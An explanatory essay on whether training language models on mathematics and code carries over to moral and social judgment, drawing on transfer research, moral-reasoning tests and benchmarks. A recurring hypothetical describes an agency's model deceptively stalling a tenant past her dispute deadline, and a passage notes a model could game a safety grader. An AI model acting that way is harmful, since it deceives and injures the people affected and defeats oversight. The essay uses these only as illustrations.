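# Does training on mathematics, code and logic improve moral and social judgment in AI models?

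## The claim and its parts

Formal discipline is the theory that studying an abstract subject strengthens general mental powers, which then help in any subject. It grew out of faculty psychology, which viewed the mind as a collection of separate powers, such as memory and reasoning, that exercise can strengthen. The theory gave schools a reason to require mathematics and Latin even of pupils who would never use them again, because studying them was supposed to improve pupils' judgment in other matters, such as contracts or quarrels between neighbours. Psychologists have been testing the theory since 1901, when Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that they share elements. Transfer is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another, and it can be positive, zero or negative.

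There is a similar idea about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on large amounts of mathematics and computer code, and many researchers think this helps the models reason better about other things. It is then easy to conclude that a model that reasons better will also judge better, and so behave better.

### Who makes the claim

An early and much-cited statement dates from December 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out. In a post written at the Allen Institute for AI, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) tried to trace ChatGPT's abilities to the stages of its training. They were especially interested in chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in written steps before it answers. By elimination, they identified training on code as the "number one suspect" for the source of this ability. The original GPT-3 had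 no training on code and could not do it. A successor that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions did it poorly, so instruction tuning was probably not the source. A later model with heavy training on code did it well, and so did Google's PaLM, with 5% code in its data. They added the intuition that writing a procedure resembles solving a task step by step, and that dividing a program into objects resembles breaking a complex task into simpler ones.

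Interconnects' *Code*, a newsletter essay that reproduces this argument, calls the evidence circumstantial, and *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) describes the argument as speculation. Both descriptions seem fair, because commercial models differ in many ways that their makers do not disclose, and a comparison between two of them cannot isolate the effect of code. The argument is the best-known source for the idea that code improves reasoning, but its claim was narrow. According to a reader's summary, *Reading Notes of How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, the three authors thought complex reasoning probably came from code, but credited neutral, objective and safe answers to training on human feedback.

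Later papers appeal openly to the human precedent. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise, still disputed by psychologists, that solving mathematical problems improves people's general reasoning, and tests a "math for AI" vision based on it. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) trains models first on abstract symbol sequences, "much like humans learning simple logic and mathematics before higher reasoning", and reports gains on language and code. Researchers disagree about code itself. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) credits the gains to documents that mix code or mathematics with explanation, and not to programs alone.

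All of this concerns reasoning. No prominent author appears to have defended the strong moral version, that training on mathematics and code makes a model treat people better, though some hold related views. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* holds that current systems are probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human, and recommends trying the best ones with their reasoning mode switched on, but this is a claim about the models' ability, not its cause. Harry Law's essay *Alignment by Default*, summarised in *Are base models aligned by default?*, argues that a model absorbs people's norms from human text as it gets better at predicting what they write. If Law is right, training on code might do nothing for a model's values, and might even harm them where code replaces ordinary writing. The strong version is worth breaking into its parts mainly because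 readers can infer it without noticing, rather than because anyone defends it.

### Three claims in one

"Formal training" here means training on mathematics, code, logic or other rule-governed symbols. People who say that it makes a model, or a pupil, think better may mean any of these:

1. The reasoning claim: formal training improves reasoning outside its own field.
2. The judgment claim: it improves moral and social judgment. Moral judgment is noticing what matters ethically in a case, weighing it and reaching a defensible verdict. Social judgment is working out what others believe, want and feel, and acting well among them.
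3. The conduct claim: it improves conduct, which is what a person or model does, as distinct from how well it reasons about what to do.

Evidence for one part of the claim is not evidence for the next. Suppose a letting agency uses a model to handle its correspondence, and the developer then trains the model extensively on mathematics. The model gets better at reading contracts. It finds a clause giving tenants 14 days to dispute a deduction from their deposit, and works out that a tenant who has written twice to ask how to dispute hers has four days left. Its reasoning has improved in tenancy matters, which nobody trained it on. But the agency has told it to recover as much money as it can, so it stalls the tenant with a polite letter asking for photographs the agency does not need, and the deadline passes.

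The reasoning claim holds for this model, but the conduct claim fails. Worse, the better reasoning made the bad conduct possible, since the older version would have overlooked the clause and simply answered her question. The model might even do well on judgment. If asked in a separate conversation whether an agent may stall a tenant past a deadline, it could give an excellent answer about honesty and unequal power. Philosophers of AI call a general form of this point the orthogonality thesis, which is that an agent with any level of capability could in principle have any goals. One need not fully accept the thesis to see that making a model more capable does not determine what goals it will use that capability for.

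Better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to better judgment. It helps someone whose moral mistakes come from bad inference, but it does much less for someone who never noticed what mattered, for example that a tenant was worried.

### How a language model is made

Developers train a model in stages and can add formal material at any of them. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model reads an enormous body of text in small pieces, or tokens, and learns to predict each next one. Zhao and colleagues used about 10 trillion tokens for their experiments and put the usual share of code in general-purpose models' training data at roughly 10% to 30%. Mid-training continues this prediction on chosen data, such as a large collection of mathematical writing. Some researchers also add a short stage before pretraining, called pre-pretraining, on meaningless sequences such as balanced brackets.

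After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training teaches it to answer them. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own attempts, and the training procedure rewards the better ones. For mathematics, the reward can be simple. In one scheme that Zhou and colleagues studied, the model must put its final answer inside a marked box, and a program penalises it for ignoring the format and rewards it if the boxed answer matches the known one. For code, Interconnects sketched a scale that gives −2 for a syntax error, between −1 and 0 depending on how much of the program runs, and between 0 and 1 for the tests it passes. Neither scheme needs a human to read the attempt. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues attribute recent advances in reasoning primarily to text prediction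 followed by RL. The best-known models trained this way are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought, called the thinking trace, before they answer.

Developers favour mathematics and code partly because the answers can be checked. Zhou and colleagues call mathematical problem-solving one of the few domains where developers can generate long and intricate solutions in large volumes and also verify them. Code is also more structured and less noisy than most web pages, as Zhao and colleagues note, and Petty and colleagues add that programmers clean it with bug-checking tools and that its meaning is tied to what the program does. Slightly better code also sells for more than slightly better emails, according to Interconnects. Developers would therefore train on code even if doing so did not improve any other skill, so its use in every leading model is not evidence that it does.

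The judgment claim is attractive largely because moral cases have no answer key. If it were true, developers could improve a model's moral judgment by training it on problems that are easy to grade. The alternative is to have another model grade the moral cases. Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize* predicts that such graders will extend RL to countless domains, but concedes that a grader for safety provides no ground truth and that a model in training could in theory learn to game it.

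### Measuring judgment in people

The classic test of moral reasoning is psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's dilemma interview. An interviewer describes a hard case, such as whether Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and asks what he should do and why. The scorer ignores the verdict and classifies the reasons into six stages: fear of punishment and self-interest (1 and 2), social expectations and rules (3 and 4), and abstract principles (5 and 6). Most adults reason mainly at stage 4.

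Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, objected that this method credits people only with what they can put into words. People can report their conclusions but not the mental operations behind them, so the interview may partly measure eloquence. Critics' deeper complaints were that Kohlberg used a few unrepresentative cases, concentrated on justice, neglected emotion, and ranked deduction from universal principles highest. Rest and colleagues cite the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who sat with ten others on a US commission on research with human subjects. The eleven members could agree about particular cases but not about the principles that justified their agreement. If moral judgment often works that way, a scale that ranks abstract principle highest may favour people with abstract training even if they judge no better.

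Rest's group designed the Defining Issues Test (DIT) to avoid rewarding eloquence. The person reads a dilemma, for example about a father who thinks of stealing food for his starving family from a rich man's hoard, and then rates and ranks a list of considerations by importance. The P score is the proportion of top-ranked considerations that belong to stages 5 and 6. The list includes some lofty-sounding but meaningless statements to catch people who choose whatever sounds impressive. The University of Alabama's *About the DIT* reports that scores rise strongly between the first and last years of college. It also cites a review in which 37 of 47 measures of behaviour had a statistically significant link to DIT scores, though this count gives little indication of how strong the links were.

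The DIT has limitations that matter for any claim about geometry or logic. Level of education accounts for 30% to 50% of the variance in scores across large mixed samples. Students who take advanced mathematics also tend to stay in school longer, so researchers who compare them with other students may mistake a difference that existed before the training for its result, which is known as a selection effect. Scores also correlate with political attitudes, typically at 0.40 to 0.65, although the University of Alabama maintains that the test predicts behaviour beyond what politics and verbal ability explain. Rest and colleagues designed the test around what they call macro-morality, which concerns how strangers should organise a society together. It barely covers micro-morality, such as how someone treats a colleague or a tenant.

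### Measuring judgment in models

Researchers have given the same tests to AI models. GPT-4 matched graduate students on the DIT, according to *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview by MINT Lab, a research group on AI and normative theory. Such results may overstate the models' moral judgment, because their training data includes the famous dilemmas and decades of commentary on them. The philosopher Joshua May, who worked with researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere on a *Nature* paper about this problem, distinguishes moral performance, which is producing appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the considerations that matter. He argues that tests of competence need cases that were not in the training data, according to the UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. The tests also need varied wording, since some models have given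 opposite answers to the same question when only its format changed.

Stage scores are also limited because nearly every model scores close to the top. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models and had another model classify the answers. About 86% of the answers fell in stages 5 and 6, compared with about 20% for human adults, and even the lowest-scoring model averaged 5.0. When nearly all models score this high, the scale cannot show whether training on mathematics raised any model's score. The study also found that some models gave stage 5 or 6 justifications while choosing actions that fitted stage 3 or 4. This suggests a gap between judgment and choice but does not establish one, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend the same action with reasons from several stages. Choosing an action in a written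 dilemma is also different from carrying it out.

Scoring with rubrics avoids the ceiling. For *MoReBench* (2025), a test by Chiu and colleagues, 53 experts in moral philosophy helped write 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios. Each criterion describes something a good analysis should include or avoid, with a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A grading model checks the thinking trace or the final answer against these criteria. A response that meets every desirable criterion and no undesirable one scores 100, and one that meets every undesirable criterion and no desirable one scores 0. Responses get no points for their verdict. When two groups of experts argued for opposite conclusions on the same cases, their average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, which is not a significant difference.

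A rubric score doesn't show which considerations a model could have raised but didn't. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked models to write rubrics instead of answers. Three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the points in the human rubrics, though their ordinary answers had scored only 68 to 72. The gap was wider for four small models, which covered 81% to 86% but had scored 54 to 58. A low score may therefore reflect what a model mentioned more than what it can recognise. Length may also raise scores, because longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion, and *MoReBench* publishes a length-corrected score as well for this reason. Zhou and colleagues found that training on long mathematical solutions makes models write longer answers in other fields too, so a rise in rubric scores after mathematical training could come from length alone.

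Most written scenarios also identify the facts that matter, so the model doesn't have to. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared models with non-expert humans. The models generally did better on ready-made vignettes, but when the relevant facts were mixed in with irrelevant ones, several of the models, which are now old, did significantly worse than the humans.

Social judgment needs other tests. In mental-state questions, someone moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the model must say where the owner will look for it. A right answer shows that the model can track a false belief, a skill that can be used to deceive people as well as to help them. In economic games, the model divides a sum of money with a stranger, or decides whether to cooperate with a partner who may cheat. These games record choices rather than opinions, but no real money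 is at stake, and a model may recognise the game and give the textbook solution.

Refusal tests come closest to measuring conduct. Researchers send a model harmful requests and count how many it declines. A model that declined everything would get a perfect score, so careful researchers also count refusals of harmless requests. The method only covers harm that a user asks for. The letting agency's model could get a perfect score, because its instruction to recover money was ordinary and nobody told it to stall the tenant.

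## Theories of why formal training should or should not carry over

Whether mathematical training should raise scores on tests of judgment depends on how training on one task carries over to another, which psychologists call transfer. Transfer is near when the new task closely resembles the practised one, and far when it does not. Transfer from geometry to a dispute with a landlord would be very far. Educators and psychologists have proposed several explanations of transfer that lead to quite different expectations about moral judgment.

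### Faculties strengthened by exercise

According to Heck's *Mental Discipline and Educational Values* (1912), Greek and Roman schools already relied on something like formal discipline, but the first clear statements of the theory date from the seventeenth century, especially from the philosopher John Locke. Locke's *Of the Conduct of the Understanding*, published posthumously in 1706, compares the mind to the body. A hedge-cutter past fifty cannot be made into a fine dancer because he has never practised, and Locke thought most people reason badly for the same reason. He considered mathematics the best practice and wanted everyone with enough leisure to study it, "not so much to make them mathematicians as to make them reasonable creatures", expecting them to "transfer" the habit to other subjects. He thought that proofs would teach students to follow a long chain of consequences and set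 aside whatever did not bear on the question, and that getting stuck would teach them to distrust their own cleverness.

Locke was more cautious than many of his followers. He thought that someone who reasons well about one subject may be unable to reason about another until he has practised it, and he observed that men who are sharp at making a bargain can appear "perfectly stupid" about religion. He also saw that one sound demonstration settles a theorem, while most questions in life involve only probability and require a person to weigh all the arguments on both sides. He did not expect mathematics to provide moral ideas either. He asked how anyone could know whether he was obliged to be just without settled ideas of obligation and justice, and he wanted people to take care to acquire such ideas.

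Schools adopted a cruder version. Latin was losing its practical use as people came to govern, write and teach in their own languages. Heck describes how people then used formal discipline to defend Latin, arguing that the process of learning mattered more than the thing learned. In the United States, Greek, Latin and mathematics still made up most of the high-school and college curriculum in the 1880s. Many defenders of this curriculum relied on faculty psychology and compared the mind's powers to muscles.

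Faculty theory predicts that formal training will improve moral judgment. If the same faculty of judgment handles both geometry and quarrels, a pupil who strengthens it on geometry will judge quarrels better, and the subject of the exercises hardly matters. Bennett (1907), in *Formal Discipline*, records that some educators accepted this conclusion and held that pagan literature would help a future Christian in morals and religion as much as Jewish literature would.

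The German philosopher Johann Friedrich Herbart rejected separate mental faculties in the early nineteenth century, and his followers ridiculed the idea that content doesn't matter. Heck reports that one of them, Adams, showed that if content didn't matter, Fagin's school for pickpockets in *Oliver Twist* would give a superior education. The argument also applies to social judgment, since picking pockets plausibly trains attention, patience and a feel for what other people are noticing, but doesn't make the boys treat anyone better.

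The American philosopher John Dewey went further in *Preparation, Unfolding, and Formal Discipline*, a chapter of his *Democracy and Education* (1916). He called the supposed faculties "purely mythological", because people always see or remember something in particular. A pupil who learns spelling by attending only to the shapes of words may improve only at noticing the shapes of words. Dewey thought training is general when the activity itself is broad and keeps changing, as in a game but not in an exercise with pulley weights. He therefore thought an expert in mathematics or engineering can be "inept and ill-advised" outside the specialty, unless the training connected the subject with human affairs.

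In Dewey's view, the effect of mathematics on moral judgment depends on how schools teach it. Algebra drills should do very little, while working out who gains and who loses under two tax schedules might do more. He thought literature and religion were just as narrowing when teachers cut them off from social life. But he argued for this view without measuring the effects, and it is hard to tell in advance which kinds of training count as broad.

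### Identical elements

Thorndike developed his theory from his experiments with Woodworth. It replaced the faculties with much smaller units, the identical elements that two tasks share. He wrote in 1903 that practice in addition improves multiplication because multiplication is partly addition, and because both require similar eye movements and the habit of ignoring everything but the numbers. By "identical" he meant literally the same cell action in the brain. Nobody could observe this directly, so he admitted that it is often impossible to tell exactly what two abilities share, though he thought an approximate answer was usually easy.

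Thorndike expected training in one area to improve performance in others, but by much less than in the area trained. He wrote that doubling a boy's ability to reason about arithmetic does not double his ability to reason about chess or economic history, and that football never adds as much to a boy's moral courage as to his courage in the game.

The theory's prediction for moral judgment depends on what a proof and a moral problem have in common. Both require a person to read carefully, keep several conditions in mind and check whether a conclusion follows. A pupil who learns these habits from geometry should do somewhat better on moral problems that require them, such as deciding whether a rule about deposits covers a particular deduction from a tenant's deposit. But a proof involves little that resembles noticing that the tenant is worried or deciding how much her worry should count, so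 the theory gives no reason to expect improvement in those skills.

Thorndike used "element" loosely enough to include ideas of method and general principles, so a defender of the theory can explain almost any successful transfer afterwards by finding something the tasks shared. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a review of research on far transfer, attributes a century of unresolved argument to a similar vagueness. Researchers had not specified how training and test could differ, so they compared "apples and oranges". The review lists nine dimensions on which the two can differ and argues that no single number can represent the size of far transfer.

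### Identical elements in a neural network

For a neural network, one can be much more exact about what two tasks share. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, and a large language model has billions of them. The loss on a task measures how badly the network does on it. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. In the simplest form of training on a task A, each step moves the parameters a little way against A's gradient:

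θ′ = θ − η ∇L_A

Here θ stands for the parameters before the step, θ′ for the parameters after it, L_A for the loss on A and η for the step size. The step also changes the loss on any other task B that uses the same network. To estimate the change, multiply each entry of B's gradient by the change in that parameter, and add up the results:

L_B(θ′) − L_B(θ) ≈ ∇L_B · (θ′ − θ) = −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

*Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) derives this formula and points out that A and B can be single examples or whole tasks. *Gradient Coordination for Quantifying and Maximizing Knowledge Transference in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) also defines transfer as the fall in one task's loss after a training step on another.

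Suppose a network has three parameters, and the gradient is (3, 0, 1) for A and (0, 2, 1) for B. The dot product of the two gradients is 3×0 + 0×2 + 1×1 = 1, so a step on A with a step size of 0.01 lowers B's loss by about 0.01. The same step lowers A's own loss by about 0.1, because the dot product of A's gradient with itself is 10. All of the help to B comes through the third parameter, the only one for which both gradients are nonzero.

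Now let B's gradient be (0, 2, −1). The product is 3×0 + 0×2 + 1×(−1) = −1, so the same step harms B slightly, raising its loss by about 0.01. The two tasks still share the third parameter, but reducing their losses requires moving it in opposite directions.

If the third entry in B's gradient were 0, a step on A would have no effect on B, to a first approximation. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) shows this more generally for tasks that use separate blocks of parameters. This is close to Thorndike's theory that transfer requires something shared. Sharing parameters isn't enough for a step on A to help B, however, because the sign in the formula also matters. For this reason, *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) proposes a training method that favors sharing parameters where gradients align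 and keeping them separate where gradients conflict.

If A is a set of mathematics problems and B is the prediction of good answers to moral questions, the formula allows training on A to help B, harm it or have no effect. Finding out which requires measuring the gradients. Even a fall in B's loss would be evidence about judgment, not conduct.

The formula is also only a local approximation. It leaves out terms that grow with the square of the step size, and it uses the gradients at one setting of the parameters. Both gradients change over the many steps of training. Training on mathematics could therefore help with moral questions early on and interfere with them later, so measuring the product of the gradients at the start isn't enough to determine the total effect.

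### Principles the learner understands

The psychologist Charles Judd thought that transfer depends on whether the learner has grasped a general principle. In an experiment he described in 1908, boys in the fifth and sixth grades threw darts at a target under water. Light bends as it leaves water, so the target was not where it appeared to be. The experimenters had fully explained refraction to one group but not to the other. With the target under twelve inches of water, the two groups did about equally well, since all the boys had to learn to handle the dart. When the experimenters reduced the depth to four inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors because the habit they had formed at twelve inches no longer worked.

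Judd didn't report how many boys took part or what they scored. In 1941, Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder tried a similar experiment with 90 eighth-grade boys, using an air gun instead of darts. They counted the trials each boy needed before he could reliably hit a target six inches under water, and then one two inches under. Boys with no explanation needed an average of 9.1 trials at six inches and 6.0 at two. Boys who had read an explanation of refraction needed 8.5 and 5.4. A third group read the same explanation with one added sentence, about how deeper water shifts the image further, and needed 7.7 and 4.6.

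These results only modestly favour Judd. The boys who were taught no theory also improved by about three trials between the two depths, almost exactly as much as the others. Most of the differences between groups could have been due to chance. The clearest difference was between the third group and the untaught boys at the second depth.

Judd concluded that almost any subject can train the mind if the teacher uses it to show pupils how to generalise, but that none will if it is taught as isolated facts. On his account, geometry could improve moral judgment if pupils learned a principle from it that also holds in moral cases, and recognised those cases when they met them. A good candidate is the principle that a single counterexample refutes a universal claim. A pupil who understood it might object when someone says that tenants who pay late are always dishonest. Theorems about triangles don't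 carry over to moral cases in this way. The underwater target was an easy case for Judd because the same law of refraction applies at every depth, whereas it is disputed how much of moral judgment follows any principle found in mathematics.

Judd's and Thorndike's theories are closer than their quarrel makes them seem, because a principle that a pupil uses in two subjects is something the subjects share. The theories differ more in what they imply for teaching. Judd's gives teachers a reason to explain the principle and show pupils where it applies, whereas a cruder reading of Thorndike's implies that pupils should practise each task separately.

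### Schemas for permission and obligation

Research on a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason led to a theory more closely related to moral judgment. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards must be turned over to test the rule "If a card has an A on one side, it has a 4 on the other." The answer is A and 7, because only an A paired with something other than a 4 would break the rule, but most people choose A and 4. People do much better on a problem with the same logical form in which the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. They check the person who is drinking and the person who is under age.

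Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak explained the difference in 1985 by proposing pragmatic reasoning schemas, sets of rules for a type of social situation. The permission schema includes the rules that you must meet the precondition to take the action, and that you must not take the action if you haven't met it. Anyone who recognises a case as one of permission can apply these rules without knowing formal logic. *Pragmatic Reasoning With a Point of View* (Holyoak and Cheng, 1995) reports that children as young as six can solve simplified versions of such problems. People also do better on a permission rule that mentions only an "action A" and a "precondition P", so they can't be relying only on memories of real situations such as drinking in bars. Noveck and O'Brien (1996), in *To What Extent Do Pragmatic Reasoning Schemas Affect Performance*, objected that this abstract permission problem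 contained more detail than the puzzle it was compared with, which might account for some of the advantage.

If the theory is right, practice with permissions and obligations should improve reasoning about them, while lessons in abstract logic should help much less. Cheng, Holyoak and colleagues tested this prediction in a training study. The theory would count against formal discipline, but other kinds of training could still improve moral judgment, since much of morality concerns what people may do and what they owe each other.

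Skill with these rules does not make people impartial, however, because they can use it to serve their own interests. In one experiment that Holyoak and Cheng discuss, the rule was that an employee who works at the weekend gets a day off during the week. People who took the employee's side mostly checked employees who had worked at the weekend and those who had not taken a day off. People who took the employer's side checked employees who had not worked at the weekend and those who had taken a day off. Each side looked for the violation that would hurt it. A fair arbiter would have to check all four groups to catch cheating by either side. Holyoak and Cheng suggest that people focus on their own rights and other people's duties.

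### From consistency to impartiality

The best argument for moral transfer is that reasoning, once it starts, pushes people to look beyond their own interests. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because someone who steps on cannot know where it will lead. He illustrates this with a story about Thomas Hobbes, who came across a copy of Euclid open at a theorem he thought impossible. The proof relied on an earlier theorem, which relied on another, and Hobbes followed them back until he had to accept the result.

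The moral version begins with someone who has to defend his conduct to other people. He cannot just say it benefits him, because that gives them no reason to accept it. He needs a principle he could still endorse if their positions were reversed. But once he grants that his interests do not count for more merely because they are his, he will find it hard to explain why his family's or his nation's should. Singer thinks the same reasoning eventually extends to other species.

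The psychologist Steven Pinker applied this idea to history in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it. The gains were especially large on questions that require abstraction, such as finding the rule behind a pattern of shapes. Pinker suggests that practice in abstraction also helped people to step outside their own point of view, and that this "moral Flynn effect" contributed to the decline of violence. Following Singer's argument requires a willingness to consider hypothetical cases, which some of Flynn's older relatives lacked. When he asked them how they would feel if they woke up black, they dismissed the question as stupid, because nobody they knew had ever woken up black.

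Mathematics might well help here, because algebra gives students a lot of practice in treating names as replaceable. A rule that holds for every x holds whatever x is. A letting agent with this habit might see that "agents may stall tenants past a deadline" also applies to the agent who manages his own daughter's flat. But Pinker's historical evidence does not isolate the effect of that kind of training. Schooling, wealth and contact with strangers all increased over the same decades, and any of them could have made people both better at abstraction and less cruel.

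Consistency also demands less than impartiality. A person who thinks that everyone should pursue their own interests holds a general principle. The philosopher R. M. Hare described a harder case, the fanatical Nazi who sincerely accepts that he too should die if he turns out to be Jewish. He applies his principle without exception, even to himself, but the principle is wrong. Singer's argument requires more than consistency because it adds that people must justify themselves to others, and someone can refuse that requirement without contradicting himself.

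### Where the premises come from

This leads to the main objection. Valid inference preserves truth, which means that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true as well. It does not supply the premises. Consider this argument:

1. A person's life matters only if he contributes to the economy.
2. This man, who has advanced dementia, contributes nothing to the economy.
3. Therefore, his life does not matter.

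The argument is valid, and its conclusion is repugnant. We can't consistently accept both premises and reject the conclusion, but logic doesn't settle whether to accept the conclusion or reject a premise. Someone who is certain of the first premise will accept the conclusion. Most people will reason in the other direction: his life does matter and he contributes nothing to the economy, so the first premise is false. A course in logic would teach a student to recognise both arguments as valid, but it wouldn't help her decide which to believe.

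Most people are far more confident that the man's life matters than they are of any theory about economic contribution, and this settles the question for them. That confidence comes from outside the theory, perhaps from having cared for a parent. Locke saw a version of this problem. He thought that reasoning seldom deceives those who trust it, and that it goes wrong mainly because they start from principles that are "but a part" of what matters. When the principles are incomplete, greater skill at deduction can make things worse. A careless thinker who believes the first premise may never notice what it implies about patients with dementia, but a rigorous one will work it out and may act on it.

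A defender of formal training can reply that exposing an inconsistency is itself progress. A hospital administrator might believe both that every patient's life matters and that only economic contribution gives a life value, without noticing that the two beliefs conflict. Once she notices, she has to give something up, and her colleagues can challenge her to say what. Reformers have often argued this way, for example by asking slaveholders how they could also believe that all men are created equal.

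This reply seems right, but it depends on what people already believe. If most of the administrator's moral beliefs are sound, looking for contradictions will tend to expose the bad ones, because they conflict with so much else. If most of them are bad, she may give up the few good ones instead. She may also escape a contradiction by inventing a distinction, which people who reason well are probably better at too. Locke complained of people who reason well on subjects where they have no stake, but will not listen to reason where their "humour, interest, or party" is involved.

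## Records of students who took Latin, geometry and mathematics

The modern dispute over formal discipline started with experiments on tasks unrelated to Latin or geometry. In one, published in 1901, Thorndike and Woodworth asked a few people to guess the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres. They told each person the true area after every guess, for one to two thousand guesses. Before and after this practice, they tested the same people without correction on rectangles of the practised shape and on other shapes.

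With one exception, people improved less on the other shapes than on the rectangles, and some did not improve on the tests at all. If the practice had strengthened a general power of judging size, they should have improved about as much on both. Skill did not spread evenly among the rectangles either. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 but only 3.1 for an area of 42. Each figure came from just ten guesses, so this gap could be luck. But in four of the six sets of guesses they analysed, Thorndike and Woodworth found too many large gaps for luck to explain.

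They traced whatever carried over to particular things people had learned. For example, someone might think a triangle looked about as big as a rectangle he remembered. The one exceptional person had noticed a tendency to guess too low and could correct for it with any shape.

Thorndike and Woodworth tested only skills closely related to the practised ones, because everyday observation and some preliminary trials had persuaded them that more distant transfer did not occur. They measured performance only immediately after training, and acknowledged that training might instead help people learn the next skill faster. They listed morality as a mental function, alongside spelling and chess, but did not test anything like it.

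Thorndike and Woodworth's main method also had no comparison group that took the tests without the practice. Martin (1915), in *The Transfer Effects of Practice in Cancellation Tests*, explains why this mattered in other early studies. Ebert and Meumann trained six people to memorise nonsense syllables, saw them improve on many other memory tests, and concluded that related kinds of memory improve together. Dearborn then gave people the tests without the training, and much of the improvement appeared anyway, because taking a memory test is itself practice for taking it again. The lack of a comparison group makes transfer look larger than it is, so it gives little support to the view that Thorndike and Woodworth underestimated transfer.

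W. G. Sleight, an English psychologist, divided 84 girls, aged about twelve and a half, into four groups. One group memorised poetry, another tables of figures and a third the substance of prose passages, for half an hour a day, four days a week, over six weeks. The fourth group had no training and served as a comparison. On four of his ten memory tests, no trained group differed reliably from the untrained girls. The girls who had memorised poetry did better than the untrained girls at recalling nonsense syllables, which they recited with a regular beat, but worse at recalling the substance of prose. If memorising poetry can make someone worse at remembering prose, there is little reason to expect Latin to improve the mind in general.

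### Why Latin pupils look clever

The effects of school subjects are harder to study than the effects of practice at guessing areas, because schools do not assign pupils to Latin at random. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) discusses a newspaper article that urged American high schools to teach Latin and Greek because students who had taken these languages scored 100 points higher on the verbal part of the SAT, a college entrance test. But those students were probably brighter to begin with, and schools that offer Latin and Greek probably have higher standards.

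Suppose a school tests its pupils' reasoning in September and again in June, with these average scores:

| Group | September | June | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin pupils | 60 | 66 | 6 |
| Other pupils | 50 | 56 | 6 |

The Latin pupils were already 10 points ahead in September, before their first lesson, and they were still 10 points ahead in June. The difference between the two groups' gains is (66 − 60) − (56 − 50) = 0, so there is no sign that Latin improved their reasoning more than other subjects did. Someone who looked only at the June scores might credit Latin with the lead, which is entirely a selection effect.

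Comparing gains is much better than comparing final scores, but it can still mislead. If the Latin pupils had gained 8 points and the others 6, the extra 2 might have come from Latin or from whatever had already put the Latin pupils ahead, since quick learners often pull further ahead each year regardless of what they study.

In 1924, Thorndike compared how much a year of each school subject added to the intelligence-test scores of thousands of high-school pupils who took different combinations of subjects. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (Attridge and Inglis, 2013) reports that he found small improvements associated with French, chemistry and trigonometry, and improvements barely above zero for arithmetic, geometry and algebra. Thorndike and two colleagues extended the study to more pupils in 1927.

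This weakened the case for geometry. But every pupil was studying something, so the comparison could show only whether one subject raised scores more than another. It could not show that schooling as a whole had no effect.

Thorndike also argued that Latin seemed to produce good thinkers because schools steered their stronger pupils into it, according to an article by De Bruyckere, Kirschner and Hulshof for the American Federation of Teachers (AFT). Any subject that schools reserved for their best pupils would gain the same reputation, even if it taught them little.

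### Latin against other languages

Germany offers a better test of Latin than the United States, because pupils at its most academic secondary schools must learn foreign languages and many can choose between Latin and a modern one. Haag and Stern's *In Search of the Benefits of Learning Latin* (2003) summarises their earlier study of 208 pupils at ten such schools in and around Nuremberg, 115 of whom began with Latin and 93 with English. The two groups did not differ in intelligence or in German and mathematics marks before they started, so the study avoided the most obvious selection effect.

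After two years the groups still did not differ in intelligence or mathematics. By the end of the fourth year, many of those who began with English had also taken up Latin, so Haag and Stern could compare pupils with four years of Latin, two years and none. They found no significant differences in deductive reasoning, inductive reasoning or understanding of texts. The pupils with four years of Latin were better at spotting grammatical mistakes in German and at combining short German sentences into complex ones. Thorndike would have expected this sort of benefit, because Latin lessons involve a lot of that kind of work. Only 26 pupils had no Latin, so the study could have missed a small effect on reasoning.

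Haag and Stern then asked whether Latin at least prepares people to learn a related language. They studied 50 German women taking a university Spanish course, half of whom had learned Latin at school and half French. The two groups had similar verbal intelligence, interest in Spanish and homework hours. In the final translation test, the women who had learned French made an average of 4.0 grammar errors and those who had learned Latin made 5.9, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). The French group also made fewer vocabulary errors, but that difference could have been due to chance.

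Latin often uses word endings where Spanish uses prepositions, and the women who had learned Latin sometimes left prepositions out, writing the equivalent of "a litre milk". The women who had learned French never made that mistake. Latin seems to have interfered where it worked differently from Spanish. It may still have helped the women compared with learning no second foreign language at all, but Haag and Stern did not test that.

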